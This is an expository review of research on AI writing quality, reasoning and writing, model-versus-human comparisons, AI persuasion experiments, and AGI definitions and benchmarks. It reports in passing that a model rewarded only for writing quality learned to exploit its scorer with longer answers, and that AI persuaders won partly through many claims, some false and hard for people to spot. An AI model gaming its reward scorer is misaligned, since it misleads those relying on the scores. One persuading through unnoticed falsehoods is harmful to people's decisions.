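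A language model classified 70% of the revisions that helped on WritingBench as improvements to general qualities such as clarity, depth and completeness, 20% as corrections of facts or logic, and 10% as changes that brought the text into line with the instructions. In research reports, where the model revising the text had source material to check against, the share of corrections of facts or logic rose to 35%.

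The writing training greatly improved the model's writing but not its mathematics. Its final score on AIME 25 was 64.8, slightly below the 67.3 it got with thinking before any training. Turning on thinking, by contrast, had greatly improved its mathematics but hardly changed its writing.

### Does reasoning help if it is aimed at the draft?

These results may mean that reasoning does little for writing, which depends more on what a model has already learned, such as vocabulary, knowledge and a sense of what readers expect. This would fit AGC-Bench, where telling models to "be creative" raised creativity scores more than turning on reasoning did. It may also be that reasoning helps once a model applies it to a draft, and that the models in the pilot study spent their effort on plans instead.

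The revision experiment supports the second interpretation, at least for practical documents with requirements that a model can check. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que and colleagues, 2025) adds some support using a different method. The researchers started with good texts, such as popular stories from Reddit, and worked backwards to the thinking that could have produced them. A language model wrote a possible chain of thought for each text and then rewrote it piece by piece. The software kept whichever version made the finished text most predictable.

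The resulting chains of thought include second thoughts, such as "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward", but these are about a plan, because the text hasn't been written yet. Wang and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way could compete with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But when Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, it raised the model's WritingBench score only from 71.8 to 73.1. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's method, so this is only weak evidence that second thoughts about a draft help more than second thoughts about a plan.

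A third possibility is that thinking improved the writing in the pilot study but the judge's scores barely reflected it. Suppose a judge scores each text from 1 to 10 on five criteria, one of which is logic, and thinking raises the logic score by a full point on a quarter of the tasks. The average score would rise by only 0.05 out of 10, or 0.5 out of 100, which is about the gain in the pilot study. If the judge didn't detect the better logic, the average wouldn't rise at all.

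WritingBench's judge does respond to some changes, since scores rose 12 points after the training. Results were similar on HelloBench, which had a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no gain from thinking and about 10 points from the full training. But the training rewarded models for meeting rubrics much like those the judges use, so some of the improvement may come from learning what LLM judges score highly. Four of the seven researchers had also helped to create WritingBench, so they knew its criteria well.

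The researchers asked three experts to review LLM judges' scores for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with about 90% of the scores. But the experts saw each score and the reasons for it before deciding whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the texts themselves. A better test would have readers compare essays that Qwen3-8B wrote with and without thinking, and look for errors in the arguments.

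### Reasoning models and legal writing

Reasoning seems to help more with legal questions. In *LegalEval-Q*, Li and Wu (2025) gave 49 models 60 questions about Chinese law, such as how and why courts punish people for crossing the border illegally. A language model commented on each answer's content, structure and language, and another program turned the answer and comments into a score out of 100. In all four pairs they compared, the reasoning model scored higher than the model it was based on.

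These pairs don't all show that reasoning improves writing. In two of them, the original was a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics that wrote very poor legal answers. The one with 7 billion parameters scored 35.8. The reasoning model built from it scored 53.4, still far below the 79.6 scored by the ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which had neither the mathematics nor the reasoning training.

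The comparison between two large DeepSeek models is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.3, and R1, the reasoning model based on it, scored 93.8. But a later version of V3, which doesn't write a chain of thought before answering, scored 94.1, the highest of all 49 models. DeepSeek evidently found another way to achieve whatever R1 gained from reasoning. The gap between 93.8 and 94.1 is too small to matter, especially since Li and Wu trained their scoring program on answers from both of these models, among others.

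The legal scores also measure professional accuracy and logic, so R1 may have scored higher by getting the law right rather than by writing better sentences. For a client, that would still count as better writing. It would also explain why thinking helps more with a legal opinion than with a wedding speech, where there is less to get wrong.

### Training for writing and testing other abilities

Researchers can also reward a model for good writing and check what happens to its other abilities. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-32B, rewarding one version only for writing quality, one only for following instructions, and one for both. ComplexBench tests whether a model can follow instructions with several requirements.

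| Reward | WritingBench (out of 10) | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Following instructions only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Both | 7.93 | 79.0% |

The version rewarded only for writing quality got better at writing but worse at following instructions. The size of the writing gain is uncertain because the paper gives the new score as 6.35 in its text but 7.05 elsewhere. Its answers also grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, which made it hard to keep to word limits. The researchers think it had learned to exploit the model that scored its writing, as students can with graders who like long essays.

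The version rewarded for both writing well and following instructions improved at both, so a model can learn to do one better without getting worse at the other. The researchers achieved this by making sure that an answer that broke a rule always scored below average. Suppose three advertising slogans score 9, 8 and 2 for quality, and the one that scores 8 is over the word limit. The software deducts 4 points from it, which lowers the average to 5. The slogan's new score of 4 is below that average, so training discourages it even though it was well written.

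Following instructions is only part of reasoning, and none of these tests measured mathematics or logic. The results mainly show that an improvement in writing can be narrow. A model's prose can get better, at least according to a judge, while the model gets worse at following instructions such as a word limit.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging kind of transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to ask the kind of questions a good reviewer asks about a scientific paper. Experts judged 572 questions by whether they took real thought to answer, cited evidence and engaged with the paper's content. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to score Qwen3-32B's questions.

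The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.07 for the original. It also improved from 64.7% to 68.3% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, and from 68.4% to 69.1% on graduate-level science questions. The writing gain equals 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, four times what Qwen3-8B gained from turning on thinking.

A person who learns to ask "What would happen if this assumption were false?" might well write better essays, and the same could be true of a model. But the researchers didn't train another copy for the same length of time on an unrelated task, so reinforcement learning in general may have caused the improvement. The model's questions were also still far worse than those of human reviewers, with expert annotators giving them an average of 0.66 out of 3, compared with 1.57 for the reviewers' questions.

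Training on a word game had more complicated results. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, used a simplified version of Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that connects some of the words on a board but not the others. For example, "platform" could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage". The software rewards a clue if another model can use it to find the right words, so nobody has to judge how creative the clue is.

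The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, although many of the gains were tiny. Its score for long stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 80% to 67%. The smallest model's AIME score rose from 43% to 57%, but its short stories became less creative.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest that training of this kind makes small models more precise and larger ones more creative, but three models are weak evidence for that. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest model's fall and the smallest model's rise each come to four problems. The researchers warn about this and acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of word association from that of reinforcement learning in general. If the largest model's results hold up, they are another case in which creative writing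 and mathematics moved in opposite directions.

### GPT-5.2's writing

A developer with limited time may also improve reasoning at the expense of writing. Sam Altman gave this as the reason OpenAI had "screwed up" the writing in GPT-5.2.

Altman knows how OpenAI divided its effort, which outsiders can't observe, and he had little to gain by criticising his own product. But he didn't support his remark with measurements. GPT-5.2 also differed from GPT-4.5, whose prose he preferred, in many ways besides how much OpenAI focused on writing.

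His explanation leaves open whether OpenAI neglected the model's writing or damaged it by training the model to reason. Both are plausible. If OpenAI neglected the writing, working more on it should solve the problem without making the model worse at mathematics, but if the training damaged it, OpenAI would have to change how it teaches reasoning. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model only for following instructions made its writing worse, but adding a reward for writing made it better than it had been originally.

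What people dislike about the prose also matters. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, scored 85.9 on WritingBench, the highest of any model they tested. In the study of drama scripts, GPT-5.2 did better at narrative efficiency than at emotional depth. A model can therefore produce thorough, well-organised documents and still write in a way that readers find tiresome. Readers could test Altman's account by comparing responses from GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and later OpenAI models to the same tasks, without knowing which model wrote what.

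### Chain of thought as writing

In a practical sense, writing is part of a reasoning model's thinking. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a chain of thought lets it spread a problem over many tokens. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Menary made the same point about people who do long multiplication on paper.

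Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 25 rises from 20.9 to 67.3 with thinking enabled, a much larger gain than any researchers have found from having pupils write. The two gains aren't quite comparable, because thinking also gives the model far more computation, whereas the better school experiments gave both groups the same teaching time. The model's gain may come partly from what it writes and partly from the extra computation.

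This process doesn't require good prose. "340 + 68 = 408" is as useful to the model as an elegant sentence, and if developers reward only the final answer, the model's written reasoning may not be readable.

In the best-known example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) to reason by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model learned to reason well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages.

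A readable chain of thought can also be misleading. Both Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues encouraged phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" in their training examples to make the thinking seem more natural. A model trained on these examples may sound thoughtful partly because it has learned the style.

More thinking isn't always better, either. After the Codenames training, the largest model got worse at the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups. Its chains of thought were longer, but it put a word in more than one group 17 times, compared with 7 for the original model. With thinking turned off, the original and trained models solved the same proportion of puzzles. When Liu and colleagues rewarded useful criticisms, their model's thinking became about 20% shorter than with ordinary reinforcement learning, while its writing score rose.

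How well a chain of thought is written is therefore a poor guide to how good its reasoning is. Someone who graded R1-Zero's chains of thought as essays would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

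## Comparisons of models with human writers

To test whether models write better than people, several teams compared the two on the same tasks in 2025 and 2026. The models often won, but the results depended on who the human writers were, how long the texts were, who judged them, and whether readers knew a machine was involved.

### Short stories and general readers

The most widely reported comparison is *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), a Villanova University study in which adults read a short story and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. Each person in the main experiment read only one story, although the Hindustan Times article calls the study a blind tasting of two. Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

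Two other recent tests compared ChatGPT's stories with people's. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used a story by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) ran a test on his blog with stories by himself and three other established authors.

| Test | Stories | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears and Weisberg | 3 by authors published in literary magazines, 3 by ChatGPT | 1,682 adults | AI 6% higher for quality, 8% for engagement |
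| Farrell | 1 by Moravia, 2 by ChatGPT-4o | 20 people | AI slightly higher |
| Lawrence | 8 by four fantasy authors and ChatGPT | Visitors to his blog | AI higher on average |

The percentages for the Villanova study come from Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). The study used only three stories on each side, so one weak human story could account for much of the gap, no matter how many people read it. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as people's but less engaging. The Villanova result could differ because ChatGPT had improved, the human writers were different, or those six stories happened to be chosen.

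Famous authors are a harder test, but Farrell used only one story by Moravia, against two by ChatGPT, so readers who picked a favourite at random would have chosen ChatGPT two-thirds of the time. Lawrence says his test wasn't rigorous. Its stories were only about 350 words long, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, and all four authors are known mainly for novels.

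In AM del Plata's *Un estudio reveló que muchos lectores prefieren los relatos*, Weisberg explains her result by saying that AI's stories are more direct and easier to process, while people's are more complex and subtle. For example, ChatGPT's stories usually stated their themes outright instead of leaving readers to infer them. If Weisberg is right, the ratings partly measure how much work readers wanted to do.

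### Telling readers who wrote it

Sears and Weisberg's readers gave a story higher ratings when they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was. Language models have the same bias. *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (Center for Digital Humanities, Princeton, 2025) describes an experiment in which 556 people and several models judged which of two texts better captured a particular style. The researchers sometimes swapped the authorship labels, and both the people and the models favoured whichever text was labelled human.

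Most readers can't tell AI stories from human ones without labels. In two further Villanova experiments, 905 people read one story of each kind and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to Arab 48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026). If about half of them took part in each experiment, random guessing would almost never produce a result as low as 40%. The readers in that experiment probably noticed a difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it. People did better if they said they knew a lot about AI, but not if they said they knew a lot about fiction.

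Readers in blind tests pick the text they prefer by judging only the words, so the results don't show what they would choose in a bookshop, where the author's name is on the cover.

### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and general readers directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate creative writing (MFA) programmes. Each writer imitated acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed description of what the new passage should contain.

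The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate. Readers then saw a human text and an AI text without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

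The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. The researchers divided the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two texts, this gives the square of the odds of choosing the AI text. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI text about 74% of the time. The table converts all the odds ratios to percentages in this way.

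| AI texts | Judged on | Experts who chose AI | General readers who chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions alone | Style | 29% | 51% |
| From instructions alone | Quality | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | Style | 74% | 80% |
| After fine-tuning | Quality | 58% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the experts judged the models clearly worse than trained writers, while the general readers judged them slightly better. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their 57% preference for the models therefore reflects a slight tendency among people with very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar result from a *New York Times* quiz, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages.

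The experts may have given the first set of AI texts lower marks because they recognised them as AI-generated. A detection program identified 97% of these texts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the more machine-like the program rated a text, the less the experts liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. Because clichés make a passage worse as well as easier to recognise as AI-generated, the study can't fully separate the experts' taste from their suspicion that a text was written by AI. But if the experts had simply favoured writing by people like themselves, they would probably have been less likely to prefer the fine-tuned texts.

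The human writers weren't at their strongest either, because they were imitating someone else's style to a detailed brief, whereas a fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. In Han Kang's case, the researchers compared the models with students imitating her rather than with the author herself. The models are also from 2024, so the low scores for unassisted prompting may not apply to newer ones.

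### Surprise and literary quality

If experts dislike AI's prose because it is predictable, researchers should be able to measure how much more predictable it is than human prose. Sui (2026) tried to do this in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, using 28 open models, *New Yorker* stories from 2010 to 2019, and stories from writing workshops.

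Sui gave a model the beginning of a story and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the author's next sentence. The model then wrote its own next sentence with the same number of tokens. The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A token with a 50% chance has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a 10% chance has a surprise of 2.30. On average, the authors' sentences had two to four times the surprise of a model's own.

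That comparison is biased towards finding a gap, because a model usually assigns a high probability to its own choices. It would probably assign a lower one to a clumsy human writer's choices too. Sui therefore relied more on a second measure, which compares how predictable a sentence is with and without the preceding story. The models' sentences followed more predictably from the story than the human writers' did. This gap was about a quarter wider in creative writing than in essays or news, while the gap on the first measure hardly differed between these genres.

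The gap was also usually wider after developers tuned a model to follow instructions or to reason. This fits Gwern's argument that tuning makes a model's prose blander. But the largest models in the study had about 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may differ.

Predictability was a poor guide to quality. The correlations between the measures and quality scores averaged only about 0.07 to 0.11, ignoring their direction. With a correlation of 0.1, the more surprising of two passages would be the better one about 53% of the time. For the authors' own sentences in the *New Yorker*, the correlation between surprise and quality was 0.02. These figures don't support Sui's conclusion that the gap "strongly correlates with writing quality".

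The quality scores also came from a program trained on experts' preferences, and scores from such programs often differ from readers' judgments of individual texts. More accurate scores might show a stronger relationship. But surprise alone is not a good measure of writing, since a string of random words would be more surprising than any prose in the *New Yorker*. In about a third of Sui's analyses, quality peaked at high surprise and then levelled off or fell.

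### Average writers, best writers and whole books

A model can win most comparisons and still fall well short of the best human writing. Suppose people's stories average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while a model's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random story by the model will beat a random human story about 62% of the time. But the best of 100 human stories will score about 9.8, and the best of 100 by the model about 7.8. An experiment that reports only averages can't show whether this is happening.

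Literary prizes would be a better test of the best writing. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection program's results supported the accusations. The publisher's check was inconclusive. Nobody has established that the accusations are true, but if they are, AI's prose can impress expert judges choosing among many entries.

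Length also matters, because a novelist has to remember what the characters know and prepare for events hundreds of pages later. Lawrence expects that people would clearly beat models in a contest of 20,000-word novellas, but he couldn't persuade enough readers to judge one. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models they tested couldn't sustain a long narrative, though they expect later models to do so.

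Sales give some evidence about whole books. Dan Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI sold less well than human-written ones. Chakrabarty also worked on that study. The difference might come from the prose, but people who publish unedited AI text may also spend less on covers and advertising. Books whose authors carefully edited the AI's text may have shown no signs of it.

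Readers who see only one story, as in the main Villanova experiment, also can't notice when a model repeats itself from one story to the next. Readers who enjoyed the first issue of a weekly magazine of ChatGPT stories could be disappointed by later issues if the stories were too similar.

### The case for AI's prose and the case against it

Most people aren't competing with novelists like Han Kang, and the Hindustan Times article points out that people have always found writing painful and that many do it badly. It says few people object to using AI to contest a parking fine or fill in a tax return, or to a second-language speaker using it to polish their English. The directness Weisberg describes is an advantage in that kind of writing. AI is also much cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning a model on an author's books and generating 100,000 words would typically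 cost $81, while their MFA writers would charge $25,000. The $81 doesn't include the considerable work of editing the output into a book.

The investor and writer James Wang (2026) criticises AI writing from experience in *Why Is AI Bad at Writing?*. He finds that Claude keeps ending its arguments with short, dramatic sentences, which he calls "mic drops", and that nothing stands out when a text emphasises everything. He used to have Claude write first drafts, but he changed them so much that he now finds it easier to write them himself. His complaint is compatible with the survey results, because a habit that seems lively in one story can become unbearable when you read the same model every day.

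A model may also be able to recognise bad writing without being able to avoid it. In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski compares language models to a harsh book critic who can't write books. He cites Chakrabarty's suggestion that models write strange fiction because they were trained on the many badly written stories on the web, but are good at spotting the same faults because they were also trained on a lot of criticism.

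Readers may object to AI writing even when the prose is good. Colleen Kirk, a professor at the New York Institute of Technology quoted in the Hindustan Times article, says a company that uses AI to apologise risks provoking moral disgust. Better wording won't prevent this, because an apology is supposed to show that someone is sorry. The objection hardly matters for a notice about parking, where AI's clear prose will often be an improvement.

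### Contests of persuasion

Persuading someone seems closer to reasoning than describing a scene does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders added, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how many more the AI added.

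| Human persuaders | Points added | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. 43 of them returned for the coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness in the first two experiments, and nobody's estimate was higher than the AI's average. Unlike in the story experiments, the AI beat the best people tested, not just the average person.

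In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the AI's individual messages were more persuasive than a good debater's, although writing so many relevant words so quickly is a useful ability.

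The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

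Sound reasoning differs from persuasion because its conclusion has to follow from true premises. Suppose one advocate of free buses makes 12 accurate claims, while another makes 37, of which 10 are false and none mentions the cost. The second may well persuade more people, but a council would make a better decision by listening to the first. The researchers also assigned each persuader a side, so the persuaders couldn't change their conclusion if the evidence went against it.

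Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who took part again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, so a friend, or a canvasser on the doorstep, might have done better.

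### What a win shows about thought

When trained writers prefer a model's passage to one by another trained writer, that is good evidence that the model can write as well as a trained person, at least in short texts. It doesn't show how much of the thinking the model did.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the instructions described what happened in a passage that an acclaimed author had already written. The students and models didn't have to invent the scene, but they did have to choose the words and decide how to tell it. In the Villanova study, ChatGPT's stories had similar themes to the human stories. These experiments tested a model's ability to carry out an idea more than its ability to come up with a good one.

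The persuasion experiments required more than fluency. To answer a sceptical voter, a model has to identify the objection and find relevant facts, which takes what Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence. A model that wrote fluent but irrelevant sentences would probably not have beaten world champions. But people's ratings can't show whether the model weighed the evidence fairly or just found a lot to say for its side.

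Researchers could test the thinking more directly by giving models and policy specialists the same conflicting evidence about free buses and letting them reach their own conclusions. An editor would put all the answers into the same style, and other specialists would judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them.

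## Whether high reasoning scores predict other cognitive work

A model that writes better stories than most people may still be worse than them at bookkeeping or physics. High reasoning scores look like better evidence of broad ability, because nearly all intellectual work involves some reasoning. But checking whether a model will outperform humans across cognitive tasks requires first deciding which humans, which tasks, and what help each side gets.

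### What "outperforming humans" could mean

A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers beats the average human, but that doesn't matter to a law firm, which hires lawyers to draft contracts. "Across cognitive tasks" is just as vague as "the average human". A model could beat people at 90% of the tasks in every job, or at every task in 90% of jobs, and only the second model could take over a whole job. The comparison also depends on the tools people have, since an accountant with a spreadsheet is far better than one without.

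Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities and give ten abilities 10 points each. A system counts as AGI only if it scores all 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
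| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Writing accounts for 3 of the 10 points for reading and writing, and both models got all 3. GPT-4 got no points for solving new problems. The writing standard was low, since one sample task was to write a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise, but the result still shows that a model can write an adequate paragraph without the kind of reasoning these tests measure.

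GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. In one sample question, a model must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, says that models fake this ability by keeping a lot of text in their context window or by looking things up in an external store. The definition also doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. A chatbot that could plan a research project on request, but would never notice that one was needed, might therefore score 100.

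*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5's ten scores average 57, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0. Averaging only affects how close an incomplete system appears to be to AGI. It can't make such a system qualify, because the definition requires full marks in every ability.

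*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a definition based on jobs instead of abilities. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

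*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that researchers measure generality instead of intelligence, and first defines generality as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. That average depends on the weight given to each task. Suppose a model scores 90% for correspondence, 70% for bookkeeping and 20% for design. For a company whose work is 60% correspondence, 30% bookkeeping and 10% design, the model averages 77%. For a design studio whose work is 10% correspondence, 30% bookkeeping and 60% design, it averages 42%.

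They also argue that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only at hard tasks while another with the same average fails at easy ones. Their second formula gives a higher score to a model whose successes are bunched at the easy end. Used alone, it oddly gives a model that can do every task up to an hour long, and nothing longer, eight times the generality score of one that can do every task up to four hours long. The formula therefore has to be used with a separate measure of how much a model can do.

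A model with an uneven profile can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, an assistant that relies on searching its saved files might outperform the top tenth of workers in every desk job, including accounting, editing and law, at 95% of their desk work. If it were cheap enough, it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. But if it couldn't form memories of its own, it couldn't score more than 90 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

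A model with every ability of a well-educated adult but no professional knowledge would score 100, but an experienced tax lawyer would easily beat it at tax law. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly argues that a model could easily meet a definition on the forecasting site Metaculus without being able to do most remote jobs.

### Why high scores might carry over

The best argument for generalisation is that models have quickly come to score near the top on very different hard tests. Most models did badly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, when it appeared in 2020, but the leading ones were close to full marks by late 2024, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Scores on more recent tests have risen faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4,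 research-level mathematics problems on which the best model had scored about 5% in July 2025. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which no leading model had reached 1% in March 2026, and 100% on a computer security test.

Research mathematics, strange games and computer security have little subject matter in common. If developers had to prepare a model separately for each, you would expect it to lag badly in at least one. Scores also rise together on less famous tests, and Zhu could predict models' scores on practical work quite well from their other scores. Someone who can't test models on a new task should probably choose one with high scores.

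Part of the pattern would appear even without much generalisation, since a rich company can assign a separate team to each famous test and choose which scores to announce. Predicting which model will do best at a new task also doesn't show that any model will do it better than a person.

Dhar and colleagues doubt even the prediction about rank. Their charts compare models' scores on two earlier versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. A model that did better on the puzzles wasn't necessarily more popular. This is weak evidence against generalisation, since a model that reasons better may still lose votes because of its formatting.

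### What reasoning benchmarks leave out

A benchmark needs tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times and that software can grade. Such tasks are usually short, with clear instructions and a definite answer. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which an AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps, had to publish a simple iPhone app. Many benchmarks test whether a model can write the code for an app, but they don't cover other steps needed to publish it, such as signing it.

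Long tasks are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. A second model that is equally accurate on each step, but notices and repairs half its mistakes, will finish with no uncorrected mistakes about 60% of the time. A benchmark of single steps can't distinguish between these two models, because both score 95%.

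Training makes the problem worse because developers train models most effectively on the kind of task that is also easiest to put in a benchmark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is one example. A sample of easily checked tasks will therefore overstate how fast models are improving at everything else.

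A model may also have seen the questions during training. Suppose it can solve 60 of 100 problems, and the answers to 30 of them, chosen at random, were in its training data. It will score about 72, because it can recite the answers to about 12 problems that it couldn't solve, and the score alone doesn't show which answers it recited.

Mistakes in the answer key lower the scores of models that answer correctly. If 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, a model that solves everything correctly scores 90. A model that scores 95 must have given at least five of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen them, not that it reasoned better. Such mistakes matter little when the best models score 30, but they can decide the ranking when the best models all score above 90.

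### Giving models tests designed for people

Psychologists have spent a century designing tests that predict how people will do at other things. A model's score on one of these tests can be interpreted in the same way as a person's only if the test measures the same ability in both.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models from 2025 a set of three such tests, which they call NeuroCognition:

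- Raven's matrices, in which the player completes a pattern.
- A search for tokens hidden in boxes, in which the player should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning.

The researchers made text and picture versions of each of the three tests. When the Raven's puzzles consisted of written symbols, nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 got 54%, and Grok 4 Fast got 69%. With pictures, people in an earlier study averaged 81%. People did better with pictures than with symbols, while models generally did worse with pictures in all three tests.

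The box test shows that a test can measure different abilities in people and models. People have to remember which boxes they have opened, and eleven people averaged 90%. Models retain nothing between moves unless the software supplies it, so the researchers gave them a record of every move. This removed the need to remember, which was the hard part for people. People's average rose to 98% when they had the same record. The models' scores are therefore comparable only with those of people who had the record, for whom 90% would be a poor score.

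Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble manipulating information that is already in front of them. But GPT-5 may just have been bad at reading the pictures. It scored 63% with pictures alone and 99% with pictures and a text description that added no information, so it could evidently keep track of the boxes once it had the information in words. Poor vision may not explain everything, though, because the researchers found that stronger models' errors were more often about tracking the boxes than about naming a box that didn't exist.

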